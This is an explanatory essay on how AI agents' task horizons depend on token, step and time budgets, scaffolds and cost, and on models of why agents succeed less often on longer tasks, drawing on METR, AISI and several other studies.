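An agent can write a program in the time a person needs to read the instructions, so it can make more attempts in two hours. This advantage shrinks when most of the time is spent waiting for experiments. If training a model takes an hour, an eight-hour limit allows at most eight training runs one after another, however fast the agent writes code.

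Running copies in parallel changes the comparison again, because 16 copies of an agent working at once can use its 32 hours in two hours of calendar time. Four people could also work at the same time, but each would still need eight hours, and an employer would have to find all four. Since the 32 hours are a total amount of work, they don't show how long the result would take to arrive.

Testers also have to decide which human hours to count. PaperBench counted time when participants' experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so its 48 hours may contain much less than 48 hours of human effort. Counting only active work would make the crossing point earlier.

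People and agents can also be compared on cost. A 12-hour run of o1 on one PaperBench paper cost about $400, or $33 an hour. At the $59 an hour that METR spent on timing people, 48 hours of human work would cost about $2,800, enough for seven such runs. Since o1 gained little from longer runs, seven separate attempts would probably have been a better use of the money than one very long one, although someone would have had to pick the best attempt.

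### The shape of the curve

No single way of counting hours suits every purpose. Changing the method stretches or compresses the time axis, which moves the point where the curves for people and agents cross, but it doesn't change whether a curve has flattened. The curve's shape also gives information that a single score leaves out. Two agents with the same score at eight hours may score very differently with more time if one stopped improving after an hour and the other is still improving.

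The curves also show how much time a better model saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This does not mean their results were 1.8 times as good, because where a curve is nearly flat, a slightly better result can correspond to hours of saved work.

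People outperformed agents in RE-Bench and PaperBench because they kept improving for longer. This advantage may be shrinking. Epoch AI has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, taking notes so that they can learn from each game. Earlier models struggled to learn this way. Even with a detailed strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives and stayed well below an expert player's 20. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over the ten games, by almost as much as people do. However, a board game gives much quicker feedback than a research project, so these models may still stop improving in longer and less structured work.

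## Experiments that vary steps, tokens and money

Testers can keep the agent and the tasks the same and change only the agent's budget, instead of giving people and agents equal time. This shows how much a score or horizon depends on the limit they chose.

### What a limit does to a score

A run that reaches its limit normally counts as a failure, even if the agent would have finished correctly a minute later, so scores depend on an agent's speed as well as its ability.

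In this invented example, two agents attempt six tasks. The table gives the number of tokens each agent needs to reach a correct answer.

| Human time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.1 million | 0.4 million |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 million | 0.8 million |
| 1 hour | 0.4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2 hours | 0.8 million | 3.2 million |
| 4 hours | never | 6.4 million |
| 8 hours | never | 12.8 million |

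With a limit of 1 million tokens, A passes four tasks and B passes two. With 4 million, both pass four, and with 16 million, B passes all six while A still passes four. A tester would put the same agent B's horizon at less than an hour with the lowest limit and above eight hours with the highest.

At the low limit, all four of B's failures are cut-off runs, which more tokens would have turned into successes. A's two failures are real, but they look the same in the results. A record of how each run ended helps only partly, because an agent that is stuck in a loop also keeps going until the limit. The record does give a range, though, if the agent would have worked in the same way with a larger budget:

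share passed ≤ share it would pass without a limit ≤ share passed + share cut off

For B at 1 million tokens, the range is 33% to 100%. The condition won't always hold. For example, METR's agents can see how many tokens they have left, and an agent that is running out may submit unfinished work.

### Thirty minutes on the web

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Software blocked the last request in each task so that no order or application went through. People took a median of about four and a half minutes per task. The agents had 30 minutes, but some often ran out of time. The fourth column of the table applies the formula above.

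| Model | Passed | Hit the limit without passing | Highest possible pass rate without a limit | Typical length of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 50.3% | 12 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 31.3% | 11 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 48.4% | 72.6% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 20.3% | 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 35.3% | 45.1% | 11 minutes |
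| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 7 minutes |

The limit can't have lowered Haiku 4.5's score by more than two percentage points, but it could have moved GLM-5 from first place to third.

The time limit probably lowered GLM-5's score by far less than 48 points, because many long runs were making no progress. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. On a scheduling task, Gemini 3 Flash sent nearly the same invalid command more than 100 times until its time ran out. Many websites also detect and block automated visitors, which extra time doesn't fix. Still, GLM-5's successful runs took longer than any other model's, so it is the model most likely to have missed some successes because of the limit. Slow servers could have contributed to this.

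GPT-5.4, by contrast, ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and its median run contained only four tool calls. A longer limit would not have changed those 85 runs, but a scaffold that prompted it to keep trying might have.

### From 30 steps to 500

The tasks in OSWorld, a 2024 test in which agents operate a desktop computer, took people a median of about two minutes. Agents needed roughly 30 steps for each, so a limit of 100 steps would have been more than enough. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report while new emails arrive. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 steps per task, so a 100-step limit would have stopped a run of average length less than a third of the way through.

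The researchers tried limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks at each limit, so raising the limit did not help. Agents dropped conditions the user had stated, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed instead of asking. Extra steps give an agent a chance to repair such mistakes, but no model spent more than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair.

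OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The next table shows the strongest agents' results with the 500-step limit. These agents could take several actions in one step.

| Model | Output tokens per task | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37,000 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150,000 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 224,000 | 54.8% | 20.6% |

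The researchers conclude that extra computation mostly produces partial progress, not finished tasks. GPT-5.5's flat completion rate supports the claim about finished tasks. The comparison between models fits the conclusion less well. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and got only five more points of partial credit, but it completed over 50% more tasks. The extra tokens may not be the reason for either difference, because the models themselves differ.

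Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but no model in this analysis completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Some of Opus 4.7's longest runs may have reached the 500-step limit. The limit is less likely to explain GPT-5.5's failures, because that model averaged only 95 steps per task.

These experiments also show that a step limit means little without a description of the scaffold. When Opus 4.8 could take only one action per step, it averaged 190 steps and completed 18.5% of the tasks. When it could combine several actions in a step, it averaged 103 steps, although it took 2.5 times as many actions. A 150-step limit would therefore have stopped a typical run in the first setup but not in the second.

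### How METR checks its token limit

METR can test whether its token limit was high enough without rerunning any tasks, because its logs record how many tokens each agent had used when it finished. To find the score under any lower limit, METR counts every run that was still going at that point as a failure. If the score stops rising well below the actual limit, more tokens would probably not have helped.

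METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one case in which the curve had not clearly levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's programming scaffold Claude Code, had 8 million tokens for each attempt. When METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens, the preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed. A curve that is still rising at the limit is therefore a reason to try a higher limit, but it doesn't prove that the first one was too low. The curve can also rise late because agents submit their work just before their tokens run out.

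This is good evidence that a shortage of tokens was not what held Opus 4.5 back on the TH1.1 tasks. It is weaker evidence about later models and longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026, which are likely to need much larger token budgets.

### The same cyber tasks with more tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger effect in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its partner Irregular, a company that tests AI models, allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run, because a model can't process 50 million tokens at once.

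Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did. Until then, testers could use modest limits because most agents soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

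success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The gains must eventually level off because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but AISI also found no plateau in simulated attacks on whole networks, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

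Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the analysis to horizons. AISI used the same method as METR, counting unfinished runs as failures at each lower limit, and calculated 80% horizons for its cyber tasks:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

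A 20-fold increase in tokens thus lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold. The trend over the past year's best models was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. These estimates may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because an agent with 50 million tokens available has less reason to use the first 2.5 million sparingly than an agent limited to that amount.

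Tight limits affect horizons so strongly because they cut off the longest tasks first. For 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the human completion time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. A task that took people twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Under a fixed limit, an agent can therefore make a full attempt at short tasks but is cut off partway through long ones, so its success rate falls at shorter task lengths than it would without the limit.

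The relationship is loose, however. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Yet Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's separate tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of the six. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, which strongly suggests that the limit had cut its failed runs short.

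AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular measurements. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit makes models comparable over time, and without it the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their horizons. The limit lets AISI continue the series without adding harder tasks, but the horizons then partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

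The results from METR and AISI may be consistent. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two public tests of software engineering. METR's comparison started at 8 million, so Opus 4.5 may already have had most of the tokens it could use. The type of work also matters, since every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a set of health questions. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

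### Does a better scaffold help?

An agent's scaffold determines how it uses its tokens. METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. With ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds an advisor that suggests a strategy, several copies of the model that propose actions, and several more that rate the proposals. The agent then takes the best-rated action. Each action therefore requires several calls to the model, so the agent can take fewer actions with the same number of tokens.

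Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using the products their developers had built for programming. METR therefore tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and compared the horizons with those from its own scaffolds. It drew random samples of the results, as it does for its confidence intervals, and recorded how often the developer's product came out ahead:

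| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Samples in which the developer's scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. For Opus 4.5, either scaffold is about equally likely to be the better one, and for GPT-5, METR's own scaffold looks slightly better, if anything.

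A likely reason is that developers design these products for a person who checks on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, though there was no user to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan, but submitted it anyway. On a task that limited the number of queries, it repeatedly used up most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers.

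The comparison doesn't rule out moderate differences. METR thinks that extra instructions not to give up early might have helped the developers' scaffolds, and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better there. It does not expect that version to have more than double the horizon. Scaffolds can matter elsewhere, as they did for o1 in PaperBench. METR also saw early signs that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using one scaffold for every model would not necessarily be fairer than choosing the best one for each.

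### What a success costs

Money makes it possible to compare an agent's budget with a person's pay. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The cost per success equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular found this U-shape in their harder tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive.

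The published figures for ClawBench and OSWorld 2.0 are enough for a rough calculation. The last column assumes the $59 an hour that METR paid software experts when it timed their work, which is probably too high a rate for online shopping.

| Test and model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBench, GLM-5 | $0.64 | 24.2% | $2.60 | $4 |
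| ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.51 | 33.3% | $23 | $4 |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $94 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $94 |

Three of the four agents cost more than a person would. The comparison understates the agents' relative cost on OSWorld 2.0, because the tasks they completed were mostly the shorter ones. It also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

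### Is the trend bought with money?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks how cost has changed across METR's whole trend. Over the seven years of METR's chart, models have become about 4,000 times larger and now generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers have also made models much more efficient, but the cost of achieving the best result could still have grown exponentially.

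Longer tasks are worth more, so the useful quantity is the cost per hour of human work:

hourly cost = cost of a run at the horizon / horizon

If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. But if costs grow sixfold while horizons triple, the hourly cost doubles every year, and an agent that starts at $5 an hour will pass $59 in less than four years. The chart would then show what agents could do regardless of price, and employers would have to wait for prices to fall before they could use those agents. Ord found signs that hourly costs had been rising.

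In the revised version of its first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared the cost of successful runs with the pay of an expert doing the same task. Most of the runs cost less than a tenth as much. METR concluded that developers could spend considerably more on each task and still compete with people.

That answers the worry about affordability for the models of the time, but it leaves out failed runs. At a model's 50% horizon, half of the attempts fail, so each success costs at least twice as much as an attempt, and more if failed runs are longer. If an attempt costs a tenth of what a person would be paid for the task, a success costs at least a fifth.

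A reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, tests the trend directly with METR's data. The author estimated the cost of each run from its token count and current prices, then divided it by the cost of a person doing the task. At the 50% horizon, this ratio had not risen over time. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the author capped agents' spending at 1/32 of the human cost. The author also argues that Ord's method considerably overestimates hourly costs.

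This is the stronger analysis of affordability because it uses individual runs, but it doesn't rule out that spending has contributed to the growth in horizons. A limit of 1/32 of the human cost rises with the length of the task. If a person earns $64 an hour, the limit is $2 for a one-hour task and $80 for a 40-hour one. Spending per task can therefore rise as fast as the horizon without exceeding the limit.

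Comparing models with the same number of tokens is a stricter test, which AISI's results allow. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, agents with 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with GPT-4o (August 2024) and 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In AISI's smaller cyber tasks, the trend is 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the growth rate with 2.5 million is about five eighths of the rate with 50 million. More tokens evidently account for part of the progress in cybersecurity, but most of it would be visible without them. Some of the progress at a fixed number of tokens may still come from larger models, which cost more per token.

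METR has since proposed a measure with cost built in. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The budget covers labor, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it, much as they led in RE-Bench's shorter attempts and trailed in the longer ones. Unlike a task horizon, the expenditure horizon rises when a developer cuts its prices, even if the model stays the same.

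### What makes two horizons comparable

AISI gives a good example of how to state a horizon. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes of an expert's time, and specifies that this figure applies to its own setup, to a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each task, and to hacking tasks like the ones in its suite. If AISI left out the token budget, a reader might compare this horizon with one it measured at 50 million tokens and mistake the effect of the budget for a difference between models.

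A report should give every limit that could end a run, whether in tokens, steps, time or money. METR mentions a token limit and a time limit on its results page but gives no figures there. The report should also describe the scaffold, including how many actions fit into a step and whether it condenses earlier work. If the limit is in money, the report should give the prices and their date. It should also say how many attempts the agent had at each task and whether the score is the average or the best of those attempts.

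Giving two agents the same limit does not always show which one can do more. In the invented example, both agents had 1 million tokens, and the less capable one scored higher. To compare the agents' abilities, testers have to raise the limit until both scores stop rising, which may take a different number of tokens for each agent. The share of runs that hit the limit gives readers a first indication of whether the testers raised it far enough, and a curve of the score at each budget lets readers compare the agents at the budget they have available.

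## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Even with plenty of tokens, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's logistic curve describes this decline but doesn't explain it. It isn't obvious why an agent that can do eight hours of work can't do 16, since a 16-hour task might seem to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation based on two assumptions. The first is that a task consists of many small steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The second is that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute the task would take a human.

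If the agent gets through one minute with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability q^t. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord gives each agent a half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−human time / half-life)

The half-life is the agent's 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, would have about a 1.2% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one eight-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing two in a row.

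Solving the formula for the human time gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × log₂(1/p)

The last column of the table shows how long each horizon would take to reach the length of today's 50% horizon, assuming horizons double every seven months.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about a third | 3 hours 52 minutes | 11 months |
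| 90% | about a seventh | 1 hour 49 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | about a seventieth | 10 minutes | 43 months |
| 99.9% | about a seven-hundredth | 1 minute | 66 months |

The model also explains why Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles in the same time.

METR's 80% horizons, however, are shorter than the model predicts:

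| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 56 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. The results for the later models are further from the prediction, partly because of how METR fits its curves. The largest changes produced by Barry's alternative methods would make Opus 4.5's horizons 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, close to the predicted 0.32.

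Still, the 80% horizons are always shorter than predicted. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao fitted success curves to ten of the strongest models on TH1.1. The curves' slopes imply 80% horizons between 0.10 and 0.25 times as long as the 50% horizons, compared with the predicted third.

### A failure rate that declines

Such a gap would appear if agents failed more often early in a task than later on. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested this idea on METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

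chance of success = 2^(−(human time / 50% horizon)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The next table shows the effect of k on agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
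| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but k had hardly changed.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade Ord, since adding an adjustable number to a formula never makes its best fit worse.

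The low human value matched Ord's 2025 observation that the baseliners' success rate fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would have given them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at noticing and repairing their earlier mistakes.

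Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would explain this perfectly, so Ord was puzzled that the model's estimated k was similar to that of other models. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any individual model.

The choice of formula matters most at high success rates. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Neither curve is reliable so far from the data. For a person with a 50% horizon of one hour and a k of 0.37, the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds, which is too short to describe anyone's real work.

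### Easy tasks and hard tasks

METR's one-hour and four-hour tasks are different tasks, and the results don't show how often an agent is still on track an hour into a four-hour task. Zhao argues that a single curve across such tasks can't show whether the failure rate changes within a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and neither rate changes.

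| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The agent fails nearly all of the longer hard tasks, so its remaining successes come mostly from easy ones. Hard tasks account for 36% of its successes at one hour and 9% at four. Because of this shift, the agent's failure rate appears to fall by almost half by the fourth hour if you look only at the averages.

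Zhao shows that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, such as METR's curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, but could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises. A Weibull fit of k = 0.6 therefore shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant failure rates but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents.

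Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper and also pointed out that METR's human curve combines people of different abilities. The low values of k are therefore weak evidence that agents or people become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs help because a task is just as difficult the second time. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the example, the chance that both runs succeed is 81% on an easy one-hour task and 25% on a hard one. The average is 53%, which is also the success rate on two-hour tasks.

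If the failure rate declined during tasks, the second hour would be safer than the first, and agents would succeed at two-hour tasks more often than they succeed twice at one-hour tasks. If it rose, they would do so less often. For a Weibull curve, the relationship is:

chance of passing a task of length t twice = chance of passing a task of length 2^(1/k) × t once

Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs. On TH1.1, GPT-5 was about as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a task of 1 hour 23 minutes once. If the failure rate were constant, the equivalent task would have been two hours long, so this result suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, with a k of about 2.2.

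The 95% confidence intervals were consistent only with a rising rate for the five strongest models on TH1 and for nine of the ten strongest on TH1.1. No interval in Zhao's main analyses was consistent only with a declining rate. But when Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with times from human baseliners, all ten intervals were consistent with a constant rate.

Runs that METR launched together could also share a problem, such as a faulty server. Their outcomes would then match more often than task difficulty alone would explain, and the failure rate would seem to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five intervals on TH1 still indicated a rising rate, but on TH1.1 only five models had enough data, and only three of their intervals indicated a rise.

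Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is, which matters to someone who needs a job done correctly every time. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four runs out of four. On average, the ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.3 times as long as this four-run horizon on TH1 and 2.4 times as long on TH1.1. At the TH1.1 ratio, an agent with an ordinary horizon of 12 hours would have a four-run horizon of about five hours. If its failure rate were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, its four-run horizon would be only three hours.

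An agent with a 50% chance on every task would pass four runs in a row on about 6% of tasks. Agents do better than this because they pass some tasks every time. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each of the tasks near its horizon that it only sometimes solved, it would pass four runs in a row on about 35% of all tasks of that length.

### Are long tasks harder from the start?

To interpret k as a change within a task, we also have to assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Long tasks might be harder from the start, for example because they involve more files to read. Success would then fall faster with length, and the failure rate would appear to rise within tasks even if it were constant.

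Results recorded only at the end of a task can rarely show whether short and long tasks have equally hard beginnings. As long as success falls with length, hypothetical tasks with equally hard beginnings could nearly always produce the same results. To test the assumption that the beginnings are equally hard, researchers have to score the same early steps in a short and a long version of one task.

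Zhao did this in four experiments and wrote down the main analyses in advance. A model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply the current value by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. The shorter task was exactly the first half of the longer one. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length. Accuracy is the fraction of runs that got every shared step right. Zhao ran one experiment with two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

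| Experiment | Model | Steps requested | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7–20.1 |
| Replication, same randomness | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8–18.4 |
| Replication, recommended randomness | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3–17.6 |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1–14.1 |
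| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0–36.7 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the recommended setting, the extra length had no effect on the first six steps. But in steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

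To find the cause, Zhao also gave the models the longer lists but asked for only the first half of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both changes mattered for gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy fell by 16.9 points with the longer lists and another 11.4 with the extra steps. That model gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 runs at the longest length, and Zhao counted these as failures. If all 69 were counted as correct, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points overall.

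Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rates returned to about the level of the first 24 steps. Splitting a long job could help in the same way, provided someone can check the intermediate result.

This is good evidence that the assumption can fail, but it doesn't show that the assumption fails for METR's tasks. Both models are small and were doing arithmetic without tools. No one has yet established whether software tasks that take humans longer also start with longer or more demanding material. Until someone does, METR's repeated runs can't show that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on.

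Putting unrelated tasks together can also make each one harder. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several in one prompt. With ten difficult science questions at once, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. In a separate test, with six questions at a time that had not been selected this way, its accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%.

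Li and colleagues found that models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. Their typical result implies that each question in a set of ten gets less than 30% of the tokens it would get alone. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain Zhao's results, because Qwen3-8B used more tokens per step in the longer task, 195 instead of 144.

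### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's own mistakes can also raise its failure rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

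If a model's accuracy per step were constant and it never corrected an error, it would have a 50% chance of completing this many steps:

steps = ln(0.5) / ln(accuracy per step)

If each step succeeds independently, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement that would hardly show up in a short test can therefore make an agent's horizon ten times longer.

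The models did much worse than this. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately and found that accuracy fell as the task went on. Differences in difficulty can't explain this decline, because every turn required the same simple operation.

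The researchers tested whether earlier mistakes were responsible by editing the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, which can include repeating a pattern of mistakes.

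Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, while the models that answered directly completed at most six. Today's agents generally reason before acting, so this effect probably explains fewer of their failures than it once did. The test gave models no feedback, whereas a programming agent can run its code and discover a mistake.

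Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened more realistic tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, adds permission checks to operating-system tasks and extra filters to database queries. For websites and simulated robot arms, it combines several tasks into one. As tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lost a little accuracy at first and then failed abruptly. The abrupt drop came earlier on website tasks than on operating-system and database tasks.

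It was especially steep for the robot arms, which the agents had to direct as they moved colored cubes:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second level | 41% | 26% |
| Third level | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, the longest tasks would have to be about 34 times as long as the shortest to produce that drop. They contained only a few more subtasks, so a constant failure rate fits these results poorly.

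Other features of the study may have made the declines steeper. The agents wrote the complete plan for the robot arms before the arms moved, so they could not react to a dropped cube. For the website and operating system tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in an initial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the later drop look larger.

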